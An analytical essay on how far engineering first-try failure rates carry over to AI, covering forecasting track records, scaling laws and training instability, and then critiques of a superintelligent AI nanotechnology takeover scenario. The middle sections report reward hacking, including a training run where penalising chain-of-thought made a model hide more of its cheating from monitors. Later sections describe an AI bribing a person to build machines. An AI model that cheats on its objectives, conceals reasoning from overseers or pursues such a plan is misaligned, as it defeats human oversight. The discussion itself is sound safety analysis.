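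A working example in nature is a poor guide to how hard a technology will be to build. Birds could already fly when Newcomb wrongly doubted that people would build practical flying machines, but the sun has not helped engineers much with fusion, because it confines its fuel with gravity they cannot reproduce. Fission reactions also occurred naturally in uranium deposits in Gabon about two billion years ago, and that did not make nuclear power stations cheap. A natural example, such as the living cells Drexler cites, supports a forecast only if engineers can use the same mechanism.

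It matters more whether the obstacle is a missing component or a physical limit. A missing component can come from elsewhere, as the hydrogen bomb did for missiles, while shielding against radiation will always need mass. But this distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight. Newcomb believed his scaling law was a physical limit, and fusion's obstacles may yet turn out to be missing materials.

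Cheap failures helped the Wrights learn quickly. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *Timing Technology*, similarly said that it took thousands of odd models to get the bicycle right and that nobody could have designed it from theory. Missile development shows that failures can be expensive if someone is willing to pay for them. The first test flights of both the R-7 and Atlas failed, and both governments launched more.

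The cases also differ in how strong the claims were. Newcomb said that no known combination could work, and one success refuted him. Rickover, Kennedy and Lidsky made claims about cost, usefulness or timing, which a demonstration alone can't refute. Engineering trouble is good evidence for such claims but weak evidence that something is impossible.

### Why famous cases mislead

These five cases can suggest explanations, but they can't show how often sceptics are right. People remember Newcomb because aeroplanes succeeded. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* already quoted his "demonstration" against him in 1911. People seldom tell such stories about the many sceptics who correctly doubted a machine that never worked.

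A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose sceptics make 1,000 forecasts and 900 are right. If people remember half of the wrong forecasts and 1% of the right ones, they remember 50 wrong ones and nine right ones. About 85% of the forecasts they remember were wrong, compared with 10% of all the forecasts.

The same selection effect also favors optimists. *Timing Technology* points out that people remember the company that succeeded with an idea and forget the earlier ones that failed with it, so the success later seems inevitable.

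Collections of bad predictions also mix different kinds of error. The doubts about ENIAC and integrated circuits rested on mistaken estimates of how often parts would fail. The New York Times' *A Severe Stain on Credulity* (1920) accepted that Robert Goddard's rocket was a "practicable" way to reach the upper atmosphere, but denied that a rocket could work in the vacuum beyond. That was a mistake about physics, so it is not evidence about the value of engineering experience.

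### Making analogies and base rates work

Forecasters can reduce the effect of selective memory by choosing comparisons systematically. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested one way to do this in an experiment published in 2007. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that nobody would recognise them, and asked what the parties would decide. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance.

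Other experts used structured analogies. They listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was to the new one, and recorded how each had ended. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast, so the experts could not pick whichever analogy suited their first impression. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

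The experiment concerned conflicts, so its percentages don't carry over to technology, but its method does. To follow it, Newcomb would have had to list squaring the circle and also problems that everyone had failed to solve until an inventor succeeded.

Reference-class forecasting uses a large set of records instead of a few analogies. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published a comparison of forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

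A planner can correct a cost estimate by checking how far similar finished projects exceeded their estimates and raising the new one accordingly. In 2004, for example, consultants examined a planned tram line in Edinburgh with an estimated cost of £320 million. The record of similar projects implied that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. This correction was in the right direction but far too small. The tram that opened in 2014, on a changed route, cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices.

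Flyvbjerg's later collection covers more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Nuclear power stations cost 120% more than planned on average, compared with 1% more for solar farms. The nuclear figure supports Rickover. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition, since solar farm builders get a lot of practice by installing thousands of identical panels.

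These figures mostly measure delay and expense. The projects in the collection generally got built, so 8.5% is the wrong estimate of the chance that a new technology will work at all.

### Whether and when

In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge these forecasts, and the panel rated fewer than half as good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. Albright attributes this difference to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could extend.

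Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored timing more strictly. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. An event predicted in 2000 for 2020, for example, had to happen between 2014 and 2026. About 38 or 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gave them a wider margin in years.

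The 86% of long-range forecasts counted as failures include those whose events came too early or too late. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. Flyvbjerg's projects, by contrast, mostly ran late, perhaps because planners who want approval have a reason to promise early completion. The even split among the forecasts may hide some optimism, because timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, which leaves out forecasts that are still unfulfilled.

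In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti examined 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of the forecasts. Kott and Perconti judged the overall accuracy "quite high" and found forecasts about gathering and processing information far more accurate than those about physical effects.

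Kott and Perconti's test was also easier to pass. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. The technology could arrive early and did not have to be common. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and turned "may be possible" into a definite prediction. Their result is therefore closer to a measure of how often forecasters were right that a technology would exist by a deadline, while the 14% measures how often they named the right date.

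They also describe a small study from outside engineering. In 1981, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into those that would happen and those that would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in 20.

Forecast scores depend heavily on who grades the forecasts. Ray Kurzweil rated 78% of his own predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. Volunteers from the forum LessWrong, using a somewhat different list, rated 42% as true or weakly true. They rated 24% of his predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true.

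In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions by three famous science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He was trying to avoid picking forecasters for their success. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky concluded that the record of such futurists was "fine", meaning good enough that nobody should dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. But choosing famous writers may still have favoured successful forecasters, because some of their fame may have come from correct predictions.

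*Timing Technology* gives examples of forecasts that were accurate except for their dates. In the 1980s, researchers at MIT's Media Lab foresaw much of what people now do with smartphones and fast internet connections, but companies elsewhere made most of the money, often decades later. Critics treated the videophone as proof that engineers misunderstood what people wanted, until phones became good enough and video calls became ordinary.

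How accurate we should expect a forecast about AI to be depends on which past forecasts we compare it with. Fye and colleagues, like Albright, found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others, and in their data forecasts about robots and autonomous machines also did better. A forecaster who treats AI as computing can therefore expect greater accuracy than one who groups it with technology in general. That advantage should shrink for predictions that depend on what AI builds in the physical world, because Kott and Perconti found physical forecasts less accurate.

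## Whether training an AI model resembles building a machine

The failures of rockets, chips and reactors are evidence about AI only if making an AI model can fail for the same reasons. Engineers specify a machine part by part and then find out whether the parts work together, whereas nobody specifies the parts of a language model.

Developers choose an architecture, which is the pattern of calculations the model performs, and an objective, which is a number that measures how well the model is doing. They also collect text for it to learn from. The model's internal numbers, called parameters, start with random values. A program gives the model a passage, compares its guess at the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning,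 in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

This method removes one common cause of first-try failure, which is that parts that work alone can fail when combined. Oxide's voltage regulator, for example, passed its test as a part and then failed in the complete computer. Every training step runs the whole model and adjusts all its parameters together, and nobody tests them one at a time. Marin, a project that develops AI models in the open, trained a 25-billion-parameter model for 74,883 steps, according to its *About Delphi*.

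Training can still go wrong in other ways. People write the software that prepares the text, calculates the scores and divides the work among thousands of chips, and this software has ordinary bugs. Training also improves only what the objective measures, on the text and tasks that developers supply. It does not correct the model if the objective leaves out something people care about or if real use differs from training.

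### Predicting the error of a large run

Developers measure a language model's errors by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about e^(−2), or 14%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, data and computing power. The most widely used form is

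L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) explains the three terms. E is the error that no model can avoid, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data and training.

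In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They used the results to design the model Chinchilla, which needed about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but divided it differently.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
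| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of the size, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts. Gopher had too many parameters for its data because an influential scaling law from 2020 wrongly implied that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says the law led developers to under-train a series of early language models.

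The mistake wasted a lot of compute, but Gopher still worked, and by the later formula its loss was only about 3% higher than Chinchilla's. Rockets have a much smaller margin for error. A single-stage rocket would not reach orbit if its structure weighed four times what its designers had planned.

Loss falls slowly as models grow. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, so halving the loss takes ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 doublings, or roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. The law holds over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one.

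Premise 4 describes a forecast about an unbuilt system as theory without iteration. A scaling law doesn't fit that description, because it summarises hundreds of finished runs. But it isn't derived from established theory, as Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is from mechanics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because its slope can differ between ranges of conditions.

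### Carrying settings from small runs to large ones

Before a training run, developers also choose settings called hyperparameters. The most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing power. Trying dozens of learning rates on the largest models would be too expensive.

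One solution, μP, rescales the starting values and learning rates so that each step changes the model's internal signals by a similar amount regardless of the model's width. The best learning rate then stays roughly constant as the model grows. *σTransfer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as large. They trained the large model only once, and the search used about 7% as much compute as that run.

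Learning rates, starting values and some other settings usually transfer from the small model to the large one, but *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) warns that choices of architecture, batch size and length of training may not. Both models must also be trained on the same dataset, and even then the method sometimes misses the best settings, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Settings can also transfer without μP, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that instability then roughly triples the error in predicting the loss.

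Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are easier to tune. They trained models with random settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for those with 134 million. The difficulty of tuning small models may explain why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in them. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. A law appeared with 64 settings and was accurate with 256.

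Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. This makes a search like this practical, because one run at a billion parameters takes as much computation as 1,024 runs at 34 million. A rocket company can't launch a thousand small rockets for the price of a large one and expect to learn from them how the large one will perform.

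Small errors in the fitted law still grow as it is extrapolated further. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of small runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged for much larger models, mainly because small models provide little information about E, the floor. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a "scaling gap", in which lessons from small experiments often fail to carry over to production models.

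### Forecasts and failed runs

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth. These results were impressive, but OpenAI published the predictions only after it had trained the model, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that fail.

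Marin avoids this problem by publishing its forecasts before it starts the runs. In 2026 it predicted the final loss of its 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using runs that took 300 times less computing. By the 2020 law, an error of that size equals misjudging the number of parameters by about 3%. Marin then forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the finished model had a lower loss than forecast.

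The first result is stronger evidence than a simple pass, because a forecaster is unlikely to predict a loss to within 0.2% by luck. If both results were counted only as passes, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

Large training runs can also go wrong in ways that small ones don't. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions, although smaller versions had trained smoothly. Each time, engineers restarted training from a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when used at a different point in training. The jumps therefore came from a combination of particular data with a particular state of the model, and testing the data alone would not have revealed the problem.

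Marin had similar trouble with a 32-billion-parameter model and added safeguards partway through training, such as skipping steps with abnormal results. The run also continued through restarts and changes of architecture, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A rocket company, by contrast, cannot return to the moment before an explosion, change the engine and continue the flight. Marin had begun training an earlier model accepting that it did not yet fully know the best method.

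Some very large models have finished training without a single jump in loss, so instability isn't inevitable. Developers are also getting better at spotting problems early. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the scaling formulas from the end of training to its whole course, which gives developers a predicted curve to compare with a run in progress.

Some models finish training but still disappoint. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for programmers less than five months later, because a cheaper model did as well or better on many tasks. Meta announced a model called Llama 4 Behemoth that April, then postponed it, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Outsiders don't know how many other large runs the companies have abandoned, so they can't calculate a failure rate for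 training runs to compare with the 45% for brand-new rockets.

### Predicting particular abilities

Customers care about what a model can do, which its loss does not reliably predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, performance got worse as loss fell, improved and then declined, improved suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend.

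Small changes in a test could alter the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, one group of researchers found a clean trend, while another, which used fewer answer choices and somewhat different models, found that performance rose and fell. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may overcome these difficulties. Some of the apparent irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. On a test of yes-or-no questions, for example, a trend that was not visible over a narrow range of losses appeared over a wider one.

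One reason for sudden improvement is that the probabilities of getting each part of an answer right multiply. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95 it succeeds 60% of the time. A developer who looks only at complete answers sees almost no ability for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the probability of getting each token right improved steadily.

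Marin deals with this by first predicting the probability that a model will give to correct answers, then using results from other models to convert that probability into a test score. Schaeffer (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used a similar measure to predict how often a model trained with more compute would solve a problem in a given number of attempts. The fitted formula stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude, while a formula based on compute and another based on model size and data stayed stable across only about two. But all three formulas were about equally accurate in predicting the success rate of the model trained with the most compute.

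*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a forecasting method that uses more detailed information and doesn't assume that performance follows a fixed formula. But a better forecast for a known test doesn't help predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

The relation between loss and ability is more dependable when developers keep the training data the same. In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. This helps a developer choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The relation no longer holds when the data changes, as it commonly does between generations of commercial models.

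Forecasts for the whole field avoid some of these problems, because many companies are trying to improve on the same tests and only the best result counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the best score on a programming test was 88%, while the actual best score was 81%. Forecasters missed by more on a cybersecurity test, where they expected too little progress. Some had judged the test hard without extending the existing trend, a mistake sceptics of new technology have often made.

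### A penalty that reached the wrong place

Developers also care about how a model uses its abilities. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a program scores code by running a few tests, the model may learn to pass those tests without solving the problem. Developers monitor models' written reasoning to catch such shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

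If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones would increase from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would conclude that cheating had fallen by more than half, even though hidden cheating had quadrupled.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

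The original mistake was ordinary, like a wiring error in a machine, but its effect was less so because the search changed the model in response. The fault improved the sign that developers would have watched, which made it harder to notice than a melted toaster element.

Similar mistakes have affected production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the program that calculated its rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. These errors show that developers can repeat this kind of mistake, but they don't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

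Researchers don't yet know how far one kind of bad conduct spreads to others. In one experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse on every test of misconduct its developers gave it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar experiment with openly available models, which learned to cheat consistently but showed severe misconduct on only some tests. When training included a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting state, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

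There is no formula for a model's conduct comparable to the one for its loss. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning and wrote that qualitative arguments dominate the existing debate. Their method may eventually allow forecasts, but measuring what made a trait spread during training is easier than predicting what a model will do in a new situation.

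Iteration evidently helps developers reduce bad conduct that they know how to detect. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Doubling a model and doubling a rocket

People who reject the comparison with rockets often point out that AI is far more forgiving. One commenter on alignment argued that developers can double a model's size or its training data at random and it will usually work fine, but that a rocket would explode if engineers doubled its fuel tanks. With the larger tanks full, the rocket would more likely be too heavy to leave the ground, because a typical rocket's engines push with about 1.2 to 1.5 times its weight at lift-off, and most of that weight is propellant.

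The contrast is real, though "usually" leaves out some of the work involved. Developers have to adjust the settings of a larger model. PaLM's sudden jumps in loss appeared only at full size, but its developers could go back to a saved copy and continue. Developers also relied for years on bad guidance from the 2020 scaling law, but this didn't stop anyone from building useful models. The commenter added that developers can replace parts of an AI without breaking it, which is consistent with Marin's changes of architecture during a training run.

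Another participant replied that the rocket analogy was about alignment, not capability. In the analogy, doubling a model's size corresponds to doubling a rocket's power, and alignment corresponds to steering. A rocket will miss the moon if someone doubles a number it uses to navigate, unless its designers have built in good error correction.

The commenter replied that training also has error correction, since the search keeps adjusting the model. This is true only of behaviour that the objective measures, and in Google's run the correction itself made the model's reasoning less informative.

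An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except in one situation in a million, where it does something disastrous. If developers score each situation from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at least 0.999999, and fixing the fault would raise it by at most 0.000001. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves in unusual situations.

Experimenting on small, inexpensive models has the same limitation. Developers can use small models to choose a learning rate for large ones because both are trained to predict text from the same dataset. But if a small model can't deceive its developers, testing it can't show how often a larger model would.

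### Growing a model without a theory

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks the field of AI lacks the understanding of a mature science. In his account, AI used to be a science, because researchers tried to develop a theory of how thinking works. They failed, and their successors found they could make progress by training enormous networks without understanding them.

Several readers objected that a field doesn't become less scientific when it has working systems to study. One compared Soares's view to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science once people started building aeroplanes. Another argued that any definition of science broad enough to include chemistry should also include AI.

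A defender of Soares replied that modern AI is more like ancient cooking and medicine than modern chemistry. Ancient cooks and doctors had useful rules but little idea why they worked. By this account, the problem is that researchers often can't explain how a particular model does what it does, not that their explanations are inelegant.

Soares's description fits research on how models behave much better than it fits the forecasting of loss. Marin's forecasts of loss are precise and public, and they could easily have proved wrong, whereas ancient medicine could offer nothing comparable.

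One critic objected on more practical grounds that developers only need to know which training methods reliably produce the large-scale properties they want, and don't need to understand a network well enough to rewrite it as tidy code. Engineers can use steel without tracking its atoms because a beam bends smoothly as the load increases. Parnas found that software lacks this continuity. A network's loss does change smoothly over a wide range of model sizes, but nobody has shown that its behavior does.

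Some people compare training with evolution instead of engineering because nobody designs a model's parts. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people want things that used to go along with reproductive success, such as sweet or fatty food, and don't choose food by calculating how it will affect their number of descendants. Soares expects trained AIs to similarly care about things that were correlated with high scores in training.

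Critics answer that evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery, not each person's learned desires, so a single person's learning resembles training more closely than evolution does. Mary Hesse's causal condition applies to both comparisons. Both can suggest that a model may acquire goals its developers did not intend, but how often this happens depends on how models learn.

### Which properties are hard to get right the first time

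The difficulty of getting a design right on the first try hardly applies to predicting a model's loss, provided that developers tune their small runs carefully and don't extrapolate too far. They can still lose time and money to unstable runs, but they can usually restart from a saved copy of the model. Even the strongest form of the argument therefore justifies only slightly less confidence in a careful forecast of loss.

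It justifies a larger one for particular abilities. A forecaster extending a trend from small models to a large one could start from the 39% of tasks that improved predictably in Lourie, Hu and Cho's analysis, which gives odds of 18 to 28 that the trend will hold. Evidence that the task has followed a smooth trend in similar models should raise those odds considerably. An unpredictable result is not necessarily a failure, since a model may turn out better at a task than the forecaster expected.

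Developers often get a model's behavior wrong at first, even in familiar situations, but in those situations they can test the model, find the fault and train it again. This resembles a respin in chip-making, in which engineers correct a design and manufacture the chip again. Retraining depends on developers detecting the fault, however, and a bad correction may make it harder to detect.

The difficulty of first-try design carries over most fully to how a model behaves under conditions that developers can't reproduce beforehand. The causes of failure are much the same as for Mars Observer or missile-defence software, because people have to rely on behaviour they have never observed in the conditions that matter. The strongest form of the argument would then require a discount, but nobody has the failure rate needed to calculate it. Developers could begin to estimate this rate by publishing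 forecasts of a new model's behaviour before they release it, as Marin does for loss, and reporting every result.

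## Whether an AI designer would need fewer tries

The failure rates for rockets and chips come from designs made by humans. An AI might be a far more capable designer than any human, so how well these rates apply to it depends on why the humans' first tries failed.

Some first tries fail because of careless reasoning. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units, and one participant in the ball-and-cup workshop missed a factor of 2. A designer that checked every step properly would rarely make such mistakes.

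Other tries fail because nobody has taken a necessary measurement. Before Mars Observer, nobody had measured how much vapour would leak through its valves during eleven months of weightlessness. Intelligence can help a designer notice that a measurement is missing, but it can't supply the result. One critic imagines an AI that has to guess a password and learns that it is the name of an employee's first cat. If nothing the AI has read mentions the cat, it can do little better than try popular names.

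A try can also fail because no computer could solve the equations in time, even though the designer knows them. A more capable designer would find better shortcuts, though nobody knows how much better.

Williams, Ross and Nieberding traced most launch failures to human mistakes, which suggests that a designer who reasoned more carefully would lose fewer rockets. But skipping a test that would have revealed an unknown fault also counts as a human mistake, and even a more careful designer would have to run the test to avoid it.

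### One order by email

The sharpest dispute about AI designers concerns nanotechnology. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes how a superintelligent AI might build its own machines. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes the proteins they encode, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds tougher machines of the kind Drexler proposed. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning he expects a superintelligence to find a method at least as good.

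Yudkowsky argues that a mind much smarter than a person would need less evidence. In theory, the answer to one yes-or-no question can rule out half of the possibilities, so the answers to twenty well-chosen questions could single out one design among a million. People use evidence far less efficiently than that. But the answers have to be relevant to the choice of design, and a designer may need an experiment to get them.

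*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the necessary data do not exist yet. In the comments, the essayist wrote that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail because the AI would know too little about the particular molecules in its design. Similarly, physicists need accelerators because they cannot learn how matter behaves at high energies from ordinary measurements.

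*Contra EY*, a forum essay from June 2022, compares the plan with the history of technology. Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but it built on decades of earlier research. Aeroplanes, a newer idea, took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need human workers for at least 30 years.

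That prediction has a weak basis. As a commenter pointed out, some of the historical intervals include years when few people were working on the problem, as with early submarines. Another commenter made the better argument that thought alone can't shorten some delays. Even in a factory that already has the right machines, a complex chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make.

### Equations that cost too much to solve

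An AI might try to simulate its machines instead of testing them, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and molecules. A computational physicist who works on nanoscale materials has explained why knowing those laws isn't enough.

Quantum mechanics describes a group of N electrons by a single state that depends on all their positions at once. If a computer divides space into K points in each of the three directions, the state contains

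K^(3N) numbers

Salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Describing their joint quantum state on a grid with only ten points in each direction takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the total by a thousand.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their joint state. The cost of its simplest version grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The cost of a more accurate method, called GW, grows with the fourth power. Suppose the simple method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer with 128 processor cores. If the methods differ only in how their costs grow, the times are:

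| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten times as many electrons with the simple method, and fewer than six times as many with GW.

Even these slow methods make errors. Physicists often test them on the band gap, a property of materials that determines the colour of an LED. In a 2006 comparison, the simple method was often wrong by a factor of two or more. GW did much better but was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

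The physicist estimated a greater than 99% chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan would need substantial experiments. This is a guess about one particular plan, and the physicist did not conclude that an AI could never take over the world.

These computing requirements rule out exact simulation of large systems, but designers seldom need it. Chip engineers study one transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component when they design the rest, rather than solving the quantum equations for the whole chip. Researchers can also train a neural network on quantum calculations for small groups of atoms and apply it to much larger ones, although the network inherits the errors of those calculations. An AI that chose its parts for their predictability could therefore work with much larger systems than the table suggests, though it would still need some well-understood parts to start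 from.

Chaos sets another limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this restricts prediction at any level of intelligence. If an initial error ε grows at a rate λ, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for a time

t = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every day and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest acceptable error. The forecast stays useful for about ten days, and measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more. Real weather forecasts also become useless after about ten days.

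Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, which may be all an engineer needs. Drexler gives the example of a water pipe, where nobody can predict the swirls inside but the tap still works. However, an AI can't redesign the people it relies on, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That could upset a plan that depends on a particular person following instructions, though an AI could approach many people and need only one to agree.

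### Ten months on diamond

Work on Drexler's kind of nanotechnology shows what calculations can leave out. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others started a project to build diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place, hoping to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In one paper, they simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time.

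Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began experiments in 2008. After ten months on diamond, they had only a few poor images of the surface, so they could not have seen whether a pair of atoms had landed in the right place. When the tip of their microscope lost its atomic structure, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They had more success after changing to silicon, where they operated a tiny switch by mechanical force, but they never placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

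The simulations were of the tool, but the trouble came from imaging the surface. A more capable designer might have foreseen the problem from other microscopists' work and started with silicon. Ten months of work by one group is also weak evidence about what a vast effort could achieve, or about proteins, which Yudkowsky's plan starts with.

### Choosing what to predict

Yudkowsky replied to the essay on nanobots that its style of argument would have failed in 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could choose proteins that fold especially predictably. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

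AlphaFold's success at predicting protein shapes is strong evidence against treating a calculation as a permanent obstacle because it takes a lot of computing. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, rather than solving the quantum equations, and no such collection exists for nanomachines. The essayist answered that a protein's shape also doesn't reveal everything it will do. Later programs have narrowed that gap by predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules.

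Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website for their book, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project and an AI thinks s times as fast as people, then

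speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If thinking is half of the work, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the speed.

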